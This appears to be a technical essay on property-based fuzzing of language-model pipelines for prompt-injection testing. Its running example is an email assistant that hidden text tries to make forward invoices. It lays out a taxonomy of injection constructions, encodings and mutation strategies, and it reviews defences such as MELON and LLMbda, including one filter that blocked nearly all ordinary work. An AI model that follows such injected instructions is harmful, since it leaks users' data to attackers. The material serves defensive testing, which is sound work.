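# Property-based fuzzing of language-model pipelines: generating prompt-injection tests and the limits of what they show

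## Attack suites, property-based testing and fuzzing

Property-based fuzzing is a way to test software automatically. The tester states a rule that must hold for every input of some kind, and a program generates many such inputs, runs the software on them and looks for one that breaks the rule. Programmers developed the two techniques it combines, property-based testing and fuzzing, for ordinary code such as sorting functions, file parsers and command-line utilities. More recently, researchers have used them to look for successful prompt injections in language-model pipelines. A pipeline is a language model together with the code around it, which fetches documents, filters text, assembles the prompt, checks permissions and displays the answer.

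### Prompt injection and the fixed suite

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the pipeline has fetched all reach the model as one run of text. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who uses a model to moderate comments and instructs it to output 1 for an advertisement and 0 for anything else. An advertiser adds a sentence to the comment telling the model to ignore that rule and output 0, and the advertisement goes through. Yu and colleagues also report that OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, lists prompt injection among the top ten threats to language models, and that Bing demotes or delists websites it finds using the technique.

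An injection is indirect when it arrives in content that the pipeline reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, and the user has no part in the attack. The user task is what the user asked for, and the injection task is what the attacker wants done instead or as well.

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant. An employee types a request, and six components handle it in order:

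1. A retriever picks the relevant messages from the mailbox.
2. A text sanitiser removes things that no honest message needs, such as invisible characters and hidden markup.
3. A prompt builder joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the cleaned messages into one prompt, with markers around the messages.
4. The model produces an answer, or a request to use a tool, for instance to send or forward a message.
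5. A permission check allows or refuses each tool call.
6. An output renderer turns the answer into the formatted page that the employee sees.

Anyone who can email the company can add text to this model's input. The employee might ask for a summary of the week's supplier messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward an unpaid invoice to an outside address.

The developers have written 12 injections by hand, each consisting of one email and one outcome that must not happen. They use these as a fixed suite, replaying all 12 whenever they change the code. None currently works, so the attack success rate, defined here as the share of attacks that achieve the injection task, is 0 out of 12.

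That figure measures resistance to the attacks somebody thought of. It is useful because the suite runs in minutes and catches any change that reopens an old hole. It is weak evidence about attacks outside the list, probably weaker than a result from 12 randomly drawn attacks would be, because the people who write the tests often wrote the defence too. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues note that a developer of ordinary code who did not think to test an edge case probably did not consider it in the implementation either. Similarly, someone who has just written code to strip invisible characters will write a test containing them, which the code will pass.

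Hiring experts to attack the system lengthens the list, but Yu and colleagues call such manual red-teaming slow and laborious. They also point out that it has to start again when the model changes, and give the example of GPT-4, whose alignment shifted significantly between its March and April 2023 versions. Replaying the 12 stored emails after an update takes almost no effort, but somebody wrote those attacks with the old model in mind.

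### Stating a property and searching for a counterexample

The 12 injections are example-based tests. Each test of this type sets up one concrete scenario and asserts how the software should behave in it, as David MacIver, who created the Python testing library Hypothesis, explains in *In praise of property-based testing* (Increment, 2019). In property-based testing, the tester describes a domain of inputs and a property that must hold for all of them, and the framework chooses the individual inputs.

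Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced QuickCheck, the tool that made this style popular, as a module of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. Their first example is the law that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The tester writes the law as a one-line function that returns true or false. QuickCheck generates 100 random pairs of lists and reports that the law held for all of them. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately get the law wrong by leaving the two reversed lists in their original order, QuickCheck finds the counterexample [2] and [-2, 1] after one test.

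Hypothesis does the same job for Python. Here is a sorting function with a fault in it, followed by a test:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def my_sort(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))         # faulty: set() drops repeated values

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))    # input domain: any list of integers
def test_my_sort(xs):
    out = my_sort(xs)
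    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))   # in order
    assert Counter(out) == Counter(xs)                 # nothing lost or added
```

By default Hypothesis draws 100 inputs from the domain and checks the assertions on each. Any list with a repeated number will expose the fault. Maaz and colleagues illustrate example-based testing with hand-written tests on the lists [1, 3, 2] and [1, 0, -5]. These tests miss the fault because neither list contains a repeat, so the faulty function sorts both correctly.

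A loosely worded property can also miss the fault. The sorting property that Maaz and colleagues give alongside those examples requires only that the output be in order, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The example on the front page of Hypothesis also requires the input and output to have the same elements, but it compares them as sets, so the faulty function above would pass. These are only teaching examples, but the risk is real, and choosing properties for an injection defence takes much more care than choosing them for a sort.

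The first list that fails may well contain, say, nine numbers, some of them enormous, of which only two are needed to cause the failure. Shrinking reduces a failing input to a smaller one that still fails. For the function above, it should end at [0, 0], which makes the fault easy to guess. The original QuickCheck did not shrink inputs. Claessen and Hughes describe shrinking as an extension by a user, Andy Gill, who gave each data type a method for listing smaller, similar values to try.

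MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, explain how Hypothesis shrinks failing inputs without a separate method for each type. A generator builds every input from a sequence of random bits. Hypothesis edits the bits, reruns the generator, and keeps the new input if the test still fails. In their worked example, a program crashes on lopsided trees, and the first failing tree comes from 25 bits. Two replacements shorten the sequence to 15 bits and then to 7, and a final swap of two bits leaves a tree with three branching points. Because the generator produces every intermediate tree, each one stays within the domain. The result is generally only a local minimum, meaning that none of Hypothesis's edits can shrink it further, though a smaller failing input may exist. For the email assistant, shrinking would cut a failing two-page message down to the one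 or two sentences that cause the failure.

Passing runs need a closer look than failing ones. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding the unordered ones. Of 100 passing tests, 49 used the empty list and 32 used a list with one element, which left only 19 tests on anything longer. Discarding unordered lists favors short ones because every list of length 0 or 1 is in order, but only half the lists of length 2 are. They fixed this with a generator that builds ordered lists directly. They call the lack of coverage measurement QuickCheck's major limitation, and warn that a large number of inadequate tests can give a "false sense of security". A generator for the email assistant could have the same problem, producing thousands of messages of which hardly any contain a workable attack.

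Failures can mislead too, because the error may be in the generator or the property rather than the program. In Claessen and Hughes's experience, errors were split about evenly among the three. The Hypothesis tutorial gives an example where the property, or perhaps the generator, is at fault. A correct sorting test starts to fail once its domain includes floating-point numbers, with [1.0, nan, 0] as one counterexample. The value nan ("not a number") can't be ordered, so the tutorial excludes it from the domain.

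In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read 100 Python packages, propose properties and test them with Hypothesis. The agent filed 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50, sampled from the top-scoring four-fifths, and judged 56% of them valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. One valid report identified a function in the numerical library NumPy that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values. One false alarm came from testing the property that Easter falls on a Sunday. A date library returned other days for various years under the Julian calendar, which its maintainers said was intended. Someone has to decide whether each counterexample is a bug, and with prompt injection that will often require deciding what the assistant was supposed to do.

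### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is the older technique and was much cruder at first. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to a 1990 paper by Miller, Fredriksen and So, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, in which "fuzz" was a program that produced a stream of random characters for another program to consume. The paper made fuzzing well known by showing that random input crashed between 25% and 33% of the utility programs on every version of UNIX that Miller's group tried.

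Later fuzzers typically begin with seeds, which are well-formed inputs that the program handles properly. Manès and colleagues describe fuzzing as a single loop. The fuzzer picks a seed from its pool and mutates it, for example by flipping bits or splicing in part of another seed. It then runs the program on the result, and a procedure called the bug oracle checks whether the run broke the rule under test. The fuzzer updates the pool, perhaps adding the new input as a seed, and repeats the loop until its time runs out. Some fuzzers use no seeds and instead generate each input from a grammar or another model of the format.

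Fuzzers differ in how much information they use from each run. A black-box fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer also records some of the program's internal behaviour, most often which parts of the code ran. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's logic and solves for inputs that reach a chosen path, which takes much more computation per input. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) explains that black-box fuzzers struggle to reach much of a program because some code runs only when the input meets a narrow condition, which random changes almost never satisfy. If the condition is one particular 32-bit value, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it. A grey-box fuzzer can at least keep the inputs that reach new code on the way there. The literature largely agrees that such feedback is useful. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*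 (Wienczkowski, 2026), a survey of 55 studies, credits fuzzing research with showing that feedback-guided generation is substantially better than random exploration at finding vulnerabilities.

With the email assistant, a black-box fuzzer would record only whether the invoice was forwarded. A grey-box fuzzer could also record that the hostile sentence passed through the sanitiser, that the model generated a request to forward the invoice, and that only the permission check blocked it. An email that gets this far is a promising seed for further tests.

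### Where the two methods differ, and how they combine

Property-based testing is usually described as checking an explicit property, while fuzzing looks for crashes. This is true of much of current practice. Miller, Cooksey and Moore counted only crashes and hangs as failures in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*. That rule is useless for detecting prompt injection, because a hijacked email assistant can forward an invoice to an attacker, display a polite summary of the supplier messages and exit normally.

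But the boundary between fuzzing and property-based testing is partly a matter of habit, because fuzzing doesn't have to use crashes as its criterion for a bug. Manès and colleagues define the bug oracle as a program that decides whether a run violates a given security policy, and the policy can cover anything observable from the run. Conversely, the property-based testing agent that Maaz and colleagues built includes not crashing on valid input in its list of useful properties.

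A property-based test draws its inputs from a domain where the property is supposed to hold, whereas Manès and colleagues define fuzzing as using inputs from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. This difference nearly vanishes for the email assistant, which has to cope with any message a stranger sends, so hostile text is part of its expected input. The two methods also differ in effort, since Hypothesis tries its 100 inputs as part of an ordinary test run, while a fuzzing campaign may go on for a very large number of rounds.

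Property-based fuzzing combines the rule from the first method with the search from the second. The developers could require that no text in a received message causes the assistant to send mail to an address the employee did not name. The oracle checks the log of tool calls for violations, and the 12 hand-written injections become the seeds. When the search finds an email that breaks the rule, shrinking cuts it down and the developers add it to the fixed suite as the 13th injection. According to *Replaying failed tests*, the testing library Hypothesis already saves every failing input and replays it on later runs, so a fault that initially took seconds to find shows up immediately on the next run.

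Yu and colleagues built a black-box fuzzer of roughly this kind for prompt injection, using human-written attacks as seeds. They entered its best attacks in an online injection competition and placed 7th among more than 4,000 accounts within two hours. The result shows that mutated attacks could compete with those written by experienced people, but it dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models or defences.

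### Two differences from ordinary software

The machinery so far assumes a target like a sorting function or a file parser, and a language-model pipeline breaks two of its assumptions.

Natural language has no grammar that separates valid input from malicious input. An image format's specification defines which files are well formed, so a parser can reject the rest and a fuzzer can generate files that narrowly violate it. A sentence asking for an invoice to be sent to a new accountant is ordinary business English. Whether it is an attack depends on who sent it and what the employee asked the assistant to do, which the sentence doesn't reveal. The sanitiser therefore cannot filter out attacks by syntax, and a generator cannot derive them from a format specification.

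Mutation becomes harder for the same reason. Flipping bits in an email mostly produces typos. Yu and colleagues require mutations to preserve the prompt's meaning, and they use a second language model to expand, shorten or rephrase a seed, combine it with another, or write a similar one. A rewriting model can still accidentally drop the injection task, and the resulting email would then count as a resisted attack even though it contained no attack.

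The other broken assumption is that the same input always gives the same result. A language model usually picks each word by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same email may hijack the assistant on one run and not on the next. Programmers call a test that behaves this way flaky. Hypothesis' *Flaky failures* explains that the library raises an error when it detects one because saved failures no longer replay reliably, debugging becomes much harder, and the search for failing inputs is misled. Shrinking also becomes less reliable. If the model happens to refuse on the run after an irrelevant word is deleted, the word looks essential and stays in. Hypothesis tolerates randomness inside a test as long as the final result, pass or fail, is the same each time. A single run of a pipeline with a sampling model can't guarantee that, so the result has to be based on several runs of the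 same email.

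## Properties that an injection defence should satisfy

To test an email, the developers first need a rule that separates a bad run from a good one. A program must be able to evaluate the rule, which excludes "The assistant must resist prompt injection". The five kinds of usable rule differ in what the tester has to observe: one component's output, the tool calls, the state of the mailbox afterwards, a pair of runs, or whether the employee got what they asked for.

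In the formulas, u is the employee's request and d is the mail the retriever fetches, part of which an attacker may have written. The developer's instructions stay fixed, so a run depends only on u, d and the model's random sampling.

### Rules for a single run

The cheapest rule to check is an invariant of one component. For the text sanitiser, with H as the set of invisible characters, it could be:

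```
for every string m:   sanitise(m) contains no character from H
```

No model is involved, so a test can try thousands of strings in seconds. Wienczkowski gives a similar rule for database code, that no query built from user input contains unescaped special characters. The same survey reports a warning that when language models write such rules, the results are often wrong or trivial, such as a rule that a function returns a value of the correct type.

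An invariant can also cover the steps before the model runs. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) checks whether a forbidden item, such as another customer's secret, is still in the text that the defence passes to the model. A defence that only adds warnings or delimiters leaves the item there, so its safety depends entirely on how the model behaves. For the email assistant, the developers could require that no message from another employee's mailbox enters the prompt.

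The sentence asking for an unpaid invoice to go to an outside address satisfies both invariants. It has no invisible characters, and it is in the employee's own mailbox. The developers' rule against sending mail to an address the employee did not name would catch it. This is a rule on tool calls and their arguments:

```
for every u, d, every run, and every call c in the run:
    if c sends or forwards mail, then recipients(c) ⊆ named(u)
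```

Here named(u) is the set of addresses that the employee typed or selected. *PerMIT* (2026), which describes a defence for agents with long-term memory, sets a stricter rule that no value of untrusted origin may reach a sensitive action unless the user endorsed exactly that value for exactly that action. The paper notes that its rule does not cover the choice to call a tool, and the rule for the email assistant has the same gap. If the employee asks for a summary of the mail from one supplier and types that supplier's address, the address is named, and an injection could make the assistant send the payroll file there. The developers therefore also need to list which tools each user task may call.

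A predicate on the final state looks at the result instead of the calls:

```
for every u, d and every run:   acceptable(u, state_before, state_after)
```

A state predicate might require that the outbox, contacts and forwarding rules be unchanged after a request for a summary. This catches harm that arrives through an unexpected tool, such as an injection that creates an automatic forwarding rule, which will leak every future invoice without the assistant ever calling the send tool. It can also catch harm that no single call reveals. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that copies a sensitive file into a repository and later makes the whole repository readable to everyone. A state predicate misses whatever the snapshot leaves out, such as a message that the assistant sent and then deleted from the outbox, so it works best alongside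 the log of calls.

A pipeline that refuses every request satisfies all of these rules. The remedy is a utility property, which sets a minimum γ for ordinary work:

```
for ordinary u and d:   P( the assistant completes u ) ≥ γ
```

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, include this minimum in their definition of a privacy defence, which must reduce disclosure while keeping utility above γ. The minimum matters in practice. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, tested a filter that has a model choose in advance which tools a task may use. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks with injections planted in the data. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, no attack succeeded, but when there was no attack the agent completed only 4% of user tasks, compared with 58% without the filter.

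### Relations between two runs

Sometimes software testers can't say what the right output is, but they know how the outputs for two inputs should relate. They call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines it as a rule over two or more inputs that, whenever a stated relation holds between the inputs, another should hold between the outputs.

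```
if R_in(x, x')   then   R_out( f(x), f(x') )
```

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a program that classifies sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct label, which makes very large test runs possible. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of 36 relations like this one on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. The average failure rate was 18%, and rates for single relations reached 80%. Some of these failures will be false alarms, because a rewrite can accidentally change the meaning.

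Relations for prompt injection work best in pairs, with one requiring the output to stay the same and the other requiring it to change. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that refunds up to $5 automatically and sends larger requests to a human reviewer. Suppose a customer emails to ask for $200. If the customer adds an instruction to skip the checks, the facts are the same, so the decision must remain manual review. If the amount changes to $3, the decision must change to approval. A system that ignored the email would pass if only the first requirement were tested. For the email assistant, the amount due in the summary must stay the same when a test adds an instruction to a supplier's message, and must change when the test edits the amount in the invoice.

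### Noninterference

The most general relation of this kind is noninterference, which researchers in computer security have studied since the early 1980s. It began as a rule about secrets. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) states the classical form: any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, so the secret inputs cannot influence anything the public sees. For prompt injection, untrusted mail takes the place of the secret. With the employee's request fixed, changing the mail must not change the security-relevant actions:

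```
for every u, d, d':   actions(u, d) = actions(u, d')
```

A sampling model can break this equation even when d and d' are identical. For a random model, the rule has to compare probabilities:

```
for every u, d, d' and every sequence of actions a:
    P( actions(u, d) = a )  =  P( actions(u, d') = a )
```

Generalized noninterference, an older relaxation, also allows for randomness but is a poor fit here. It requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the public part of one with the secret part of the other. This restricts only which outcomes are possible, and a sampling language model gives almost every reply at least a tiny probability. A pipeline would therefore satisfy the property even if an injection raised the chance of forwarding the invoice from one in a million to one in two.

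The strict rule is too strong, even with probabilities. If the summary on the employee's screen counts as an action, it must be the same whatever is in the mailbox, so the assistant can't summarise anything. Counting only tool calls as actions doesn't fully solve this, because a reasonable request such as "Reply to every supplier who wrote this week" has recipients that depend on the mail.

One repair is to compare only protected actions, such as whether an invoice left the company. Another is to state which information flows the policy permits, a practice security researchers call declassification. The developers write a function permit(d) that extracts the information allowed to influence the action, and they compare only mailboxes for which permit(d) gives the same result. For the request above, permit(d) would be the list of suppliers who wrote this week. Two mailboxes with the same list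 must then give the same distribution of recipients, whatever the messages contain.

Alpay and Alpay combine both repairs and add a tolerance ε. For every efficient attacker:

```
| P( bad | hostile d ) − P( bad | clean d0 ) |  ≤  ε      whenever permit(d) = permit(d0)
```

"Bad" is a stated violation, and d0 is harmless content with the same permitted information. The definition only measures differences, so even an assistant that sent every invoice to the attacker regardless of its mail would satisfy it with ε = 0. The single-run rule on recipients would catch that assistant. Whether the definition can detect a bad assistant also depends heavily on the choice of permit(d). If permit(d) returns the full text of every message, only identical mailboxes are comparable and every assistant passes.

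A test can check this kind of relation more easily than a live defence can. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that agent guardrails monitor single executions, so they cannot check relations between executions. *PACE* (2026) uses probabilistic noninterference as a benchmark but does not claim to satisfy it, because reasoning about paired executions requires an adequate model of both. A tester can find a violation without such a model by running the assistant with two mailboxes, though no number of these paired runs can prove that the rule holds.

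Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) set a good precedent in ordinary software with *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*. They used QuickCheck to look for violations in simple abstract machines meant to control information flow, and found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs. They concluded that it was critical to generate well-distributed programs and to test a version of the property that was easy to falsify. For the email assistant, such a version would compare the model's proposed calls before the permission check runs. A forward that the check blocks does no harm, but it still shows that the mail influenced the model.

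### Whether the action was authorised

Noninterference detects influence without settling whether the influence was legitimate. Siu and colleagues take up that question in their framework of March 2026. They argue that the same action can be proper or a breach depending on who asked for it and why, and they require four properties at every step:

- **Task alignment:** the user's goal is one the agent may pursue, and the run so far serves it.
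- **Action alignment:** the next action serves the goal. Forwarding an invoice does not serve a request for a summary.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in employee.
- **Data isolation:** each piece of data goes only where its source has permission to send it.

Five "oracle functions" supply the information for these checks. Unlike a test oracle, each is an ideal that defines what a checker would need to know, whether or not anyone can build it. Three of them concern goals: extracting the goal from the user's prompt, judging whether the run so far serves it, and judging whether the next action does. Instruction attribution identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and source attribution identifies where each input came from. In words, their combined condition is:

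```
secure  ⇔  the goal is allowed, and the run so far serves it
      and  the action serves the goal
      and  for every source behind the action:
               the source is authenticated  OR  the action serves the goal
      and  every source may send data to every destination of the call
```

The "OR" lets a user tell a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website. But it makes the source condition redundant, since the line above already requires the action to serve the goal. In an example from the same paper, a user asks the agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe site tells it to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, even though the purchase serves the goal and the run is on task. Their formula would accept it unless the permissions happened to forbid that flow of data. *PerMIT*'s rule on exact values would catch it, because the card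 number came from the website and the user never endorsed it. This rule on arguments is therefore safer for a fuzzer to implement.

Only part of the framework can be checked mechanically. If the data's origin is recorded, a program can look up whether the source is authenticated and whether a permission exists between the source and a destination. Tracking that origin through a neural network is unsolved, and Siu and colleagues call instruction attribution an open interpretability problem. The three functions concerning goals require a judgment of intent, which another language model can approximate, though perhaps not consistently when the input is hostile.

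A test author can check these properties more easily than a live defence can, because the author writes the scenario. They know who wrote every message, and they can list the permitted calls for each user task in advance, which removes most of the need to judge whether an action serves the goal. They can also approximate instruction attribution by removing the injected text and running the assistant again. If the assistant forwarded the invoice in many runs with the text and in none without it, the text was the cause. Siu and colleagues complain that current benchmarks don't specify who is authenticated, which goals are authorised or which flows are permitted. A property-based test has to state all three for its verdicts to mean much.

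The framework came out of a review of 87 papers, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the four properties are complete.

### A proof of noninterference: the LLMbda calculus

Noninterference can also be built into the language an agent is written in. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries labels, such as U for untrusted and S for secret. A value computed from others takes on all their labels. The conversation with the model accumulates the labels of everything sent to the model, and the model's replies and any code it writes inherit those labels. A tool for sending money can require arguments without the label U, and the program halts if any argument has it.

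Their main theorem covers every program in the language, apart from a deliberate exception for relabelling. If two starting points look the same to an observer who cannot see values with certain labels, the distributions of visible results must be compatible, meaning that they could differ only in how often runs fail to finish. Suppose that with a clean mailbox the visible result is always "done". With a hostile mailbox, it is "done" in 70% of runs, and the program halts before finishing in the other 30%. These distributions are compatible because they could match if the halted runs finished. If 5% of the hostile runs instead produced "forwarded", no change to the halted runs could make the distributions match, so the theorem rules this out. For programs that always finish, the distributions must be identical. The theorem does not rule out an attacker stopping the agent from working.

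The proof is machine-checked and covers the interpreter that calls the model. It does not assume that the model resists injections, but it does assume that the tool developer labels every data source correctly and puts checks on every sensitive tool. Applying the proof to real runs also requires the model's replies to follow a fixed distribution given the conversation. Garby and colleagues list as a limitation that their formal model places all data sources inside the program.

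They criticise guarantees that follow only copied data and ignore control flow, meaning the way a value determines which code runs. Consider an assistant with access to salaries:

```python
if salary > 100_000:
    send(colleague, "yes")
```

A "yes" that depends on a salary tells the colleague who receives it something about that salary, but the word isn't copied from the salary, so a tracker that follows copies finds nothing secret in the message. Garby and colleagues report that FIDES, a label-based defence, deliberately excludes such influence from its confidentiality guarantee. CaMeL, another label-based defence, tracks it only on branches that run, and they construct a program that leaks through one that doesn't. Untrusted email can have the same kind of influence if it determines whether the assistant forwards a trusted invoice to a trusted address, and every argument of the call would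 look clean. In LLMbda, code inside a branch inherits the labels of the condition.

Real tasks sometimes need an exception, so the language has an `endorse` command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that using it can't expose secrets, but it removes the protection against untrusted influence for that data. In tests with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded against their agent in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a text file instructed, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent had endorsed them. Removing `endorse` blocked the attack, but one of the models, Qwen3.7-plus, then completed only 30 of 48 tasks, down from 36. The low attack rate also isn't all due to the label checks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a user task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never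 appear in a plan written before the agent read anything untrusted, so the label checks weren't needed to stop it.

### MELON: comparing two runs as a defence

A live defence can compare executions if it is willing to pay for a second one. MELON, the defence that Zhu and colleagues built, runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request masked. The masked run keeps the retrieved data but replaces the request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. If the agent makes a similar tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the data, and MELON stops the agent before the call executes. In symbols, the warning sign is that the user's request has stopped mattering:

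```
P( next action | u, d )  ≈  P( next action | d )
```

MELON reverses noninterference by keeping the data fixed and changing the request. It compares only the tool calls from the two runs, since the wording of replies varies too much. It converts each call to a numerical representation of its meaning and raises an alarm when the similarity between calls exceeds 0.8. It also stores earlier calls from the masked run, because an agent with a real request may finish that request before acting on the injection.

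With GPT-4o and four fixed attack templates, MELON cut the average attack success rate, here the share of attack attempts that fully carried out the injection task, from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 68%. MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of ordinary tasks. In all of these, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a real risk rather than an error. Whether such an alarm is an error depends on what the user is entitled to delegate, and someone who keeps a to-do list on a web page might consider it one.

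Across the three models they tested, Zhu and colleagues studied 66 attacks that got through. About 73% worked through the text of the reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. The rule probably misses another kind of attack too. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice to the accountant, and a hostile message claims that the accountant's address has changed. The message contains no instruction, so the masked run would probably send nothing and MELON would let the original call through, whereas a noninterference test on the recipient would fail.

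### Properties that mislead

Requiring the assistant to give the same answer, word for word, when the employee rephrases a request is easy to program but a poor test of an injection defence. A sampling model will break this rule with no attacker present, and *From Untestable to Testable* notes that two outputs can differ and both be acceptable. Comparing their meaning instead requires a similarity score, whose errors become errors in the test. The test can also pass during a successful attack, if the assistant forwards the invoice both times and displays the same summary. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares final states instead of wording, so two phrasings of a request to book a meeting should leave the same meeting in the calendar, whatever the agent writes.

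A rule that a forbidden word, such as the attacker's address, must not appear in the output produces both false alarms and misses. An assistant would break it by naming the address while reporting that it had refused to forward an invoice there, even though that answer is safe and useful. Garby and colleagues describe a similar false alarm in AgentDojo's travel tasks, where an agent that quoted hotel reviews word for word met the benchmark's text-matching criterion for a successful attack. Alpay and Alpay use exact markers in their experiments and acknowledge that these miss paraphrased secrets, so although a match establishes a leak, finding no match doesn't establish safety. *ASEval* (2026) observes that agents' security failures show up as side effects of tool calls rather than as harmful text.

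The third property is "the detector flags every generated string". A detector that flags all mail would pass, and one trained classifier in Zhu and colleagues' comparison raised false alarms on 62% of ordinary tasks. The test may also fail because a mutated string no longer contains an attack. Even a real miss may be harmless if the permission check would have stopped the resulting call. The developers would learn more by measuring the share of working injections that the detector flags and the share of ordinary messages that it flags by mistake.

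### One counterexample or an estimate

Those two shares are rate properties, and they need different evidence from a rule that must always hold:

```
universal:   for every input x in the domain and every run:   the rule holds
rate:        P( violation ), over inputs from a stated distribution and over runs,  ≤  ε
```

A single counterexample refutes a universal property. If the assistant must never send mail to an address the user didn't name, one such call in the log shows that the defence violates the property, even if the same email fails to trigger another in the next 500 runs. One violation doesn't refute a claim that violations occur in at most 1% of runs, so developers have to estimate the rate. Their estimate depends on which emails they sample. An attacker won't sample from the same distribution, and can repeatedly send the one email that works.

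Testing noninterference in a random model means comparing how often it takes an action with and without the hostile email. A single forward after a hostile email breaks the rule on recipients, but it doesn't show that the two distributions differ, because the assistant might occasionally do the same with clean mail. If it forwards the invoice in 7 of 20 runs with the hostile email and 0 of 20 without it, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

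It makes sense to place universal properties on ordinary code where possible. The permission check should refuse every forbidden call, even one that no current model would propose, so a fuzzer can test it directly with invented calls. For the model, the property will usually have to be a rate. Alpay and Alpay show that the risk of a forbidden action being carried out is at most the rate at which the model proposes one, multiplied by the share of such proposals that the check misses. If the model proposes a forbidden forward in 10% of hostile runs and the check misses 2% of those, the risk is at most 0.2%. However, the 2% has to hold for the proposals that an attacker can provoke, and a capable attacker will look for emails that lead to calls the check misses.

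For the email assistant, a reasonable starting set of properties would be:

| Component | Property | Kind | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Every message in the prompt comes from the employee's own mailbox | Component invariant | Universal: one counterexample refutes it |
| Text sanitiser | The cleaned text has no invisible characters or hidden markup | Component invariant | Universal |
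| Text sanitiser | Ordinary messages keep all their visible text | Utility | Universal |
| Prompt builder | No message can contain the marker that ends its own section | Component invariant | Universal |
| Model | Adding an instruction to a message does not change the sends it proposes | Relation between two runs | Two rates, from repeated runs with and without the instruction |
| Model | Changing the amount on an invoice changes the amount in the summary | Relation between two runs | Rate |
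| Permission check | It allows a send only if the user task permits one and the employee named the address | Rule on tool calls | Universal, for any call the model could propose |
| Output renderer | The page loads nothing from an outside address | Component invariant | Universal |
| Whole pipeline | A request for a summary leaves the outbox, contacts and forwarding rules unchanged | Final state | Universal, over inputs and runs |
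| Whole pipeline | The assistant completes at least a share γ of ordinary tasks | Utility | Rate |

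## Turning a hand-written attack suite into a generator

Each of the 12 emails in the fixed suite combines several separate choices. Suppose one ends with an instruction, supposedly from the finance director, to forward an unpaid invoice. Its writer chose a field of the email, a way of constructing the injection, an encoding, a goal and a position within the field. A generator can automatically change any of these while keeping the others the same.

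### Counting the combinations

For the email assistant, the developers might list these values:

| Choice | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Subject line, body, quoted earlier message, attached document | 4 |
| Construction class | Open override of earlier instructions, claimed authority, imitation of the pipeline's own formatting, pretence that the user task is finished, instruction that applies only under a condition, false fact with no instruction | 6 |
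| Encoding | Plain English, another language, invisible characters between letters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, a reversible code | 5 |
| Goal | Forward an invoice, create a forwarding rule, reveal a contact's details, falsify the summary | 4 |
| Position | Start, middle or end of the field | 3 |

```
4 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 combinations
```

Twelve tests cover at most 12 of the 1,440 combinations, or 0.8%. Hand-written tests are also likely to cluster, because people have habits. If every email puts its injection in the body in plain English, the suite can cover at most 72 combinations. Twelve carefully chosen tests could include every individual value, but construction class and encoding alone form 30 pairs, so at least 18 of those pairs would be missing. Testers use designs called covering arrays to include every pair in as few tests as possible.

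In Hypothesis, the table becomes a generator in a few lines. The capitalised names stand for the lists in the table, and the three helper functions belong to the developers' test code:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

attacks = st.fixed_dictionaries({
    "field":    st.sampled_from(FIELDS),
    "class":    st.sampled_from(CLASSES),
    "encoding": st.sampled_from(ENCODINGS),     # plain English first
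    "goal":     st.sampled_from(GOALS),
    "position": st.sampled_from(POSITIONS),
})

@given(attacks)
def test_recipients(choice):
    mailbox = build_mailbox(choice)             # honest mail plus one hostile email
    calls = run_assistant(REQUEST, mailbox, times=10)
    assert all(recipients(c) <= NAMED for c in calls)
```

When Hypothesis shrinks a failing test, it tries values nearer the start of each list, so the plainest value should come first. If an encoded injection in an attachment causes a failure, Hypothesis will also try it in plain English. If the encoding remains after shrinking, it probably matters to the failure, although the model's randomness can make this result wrong.

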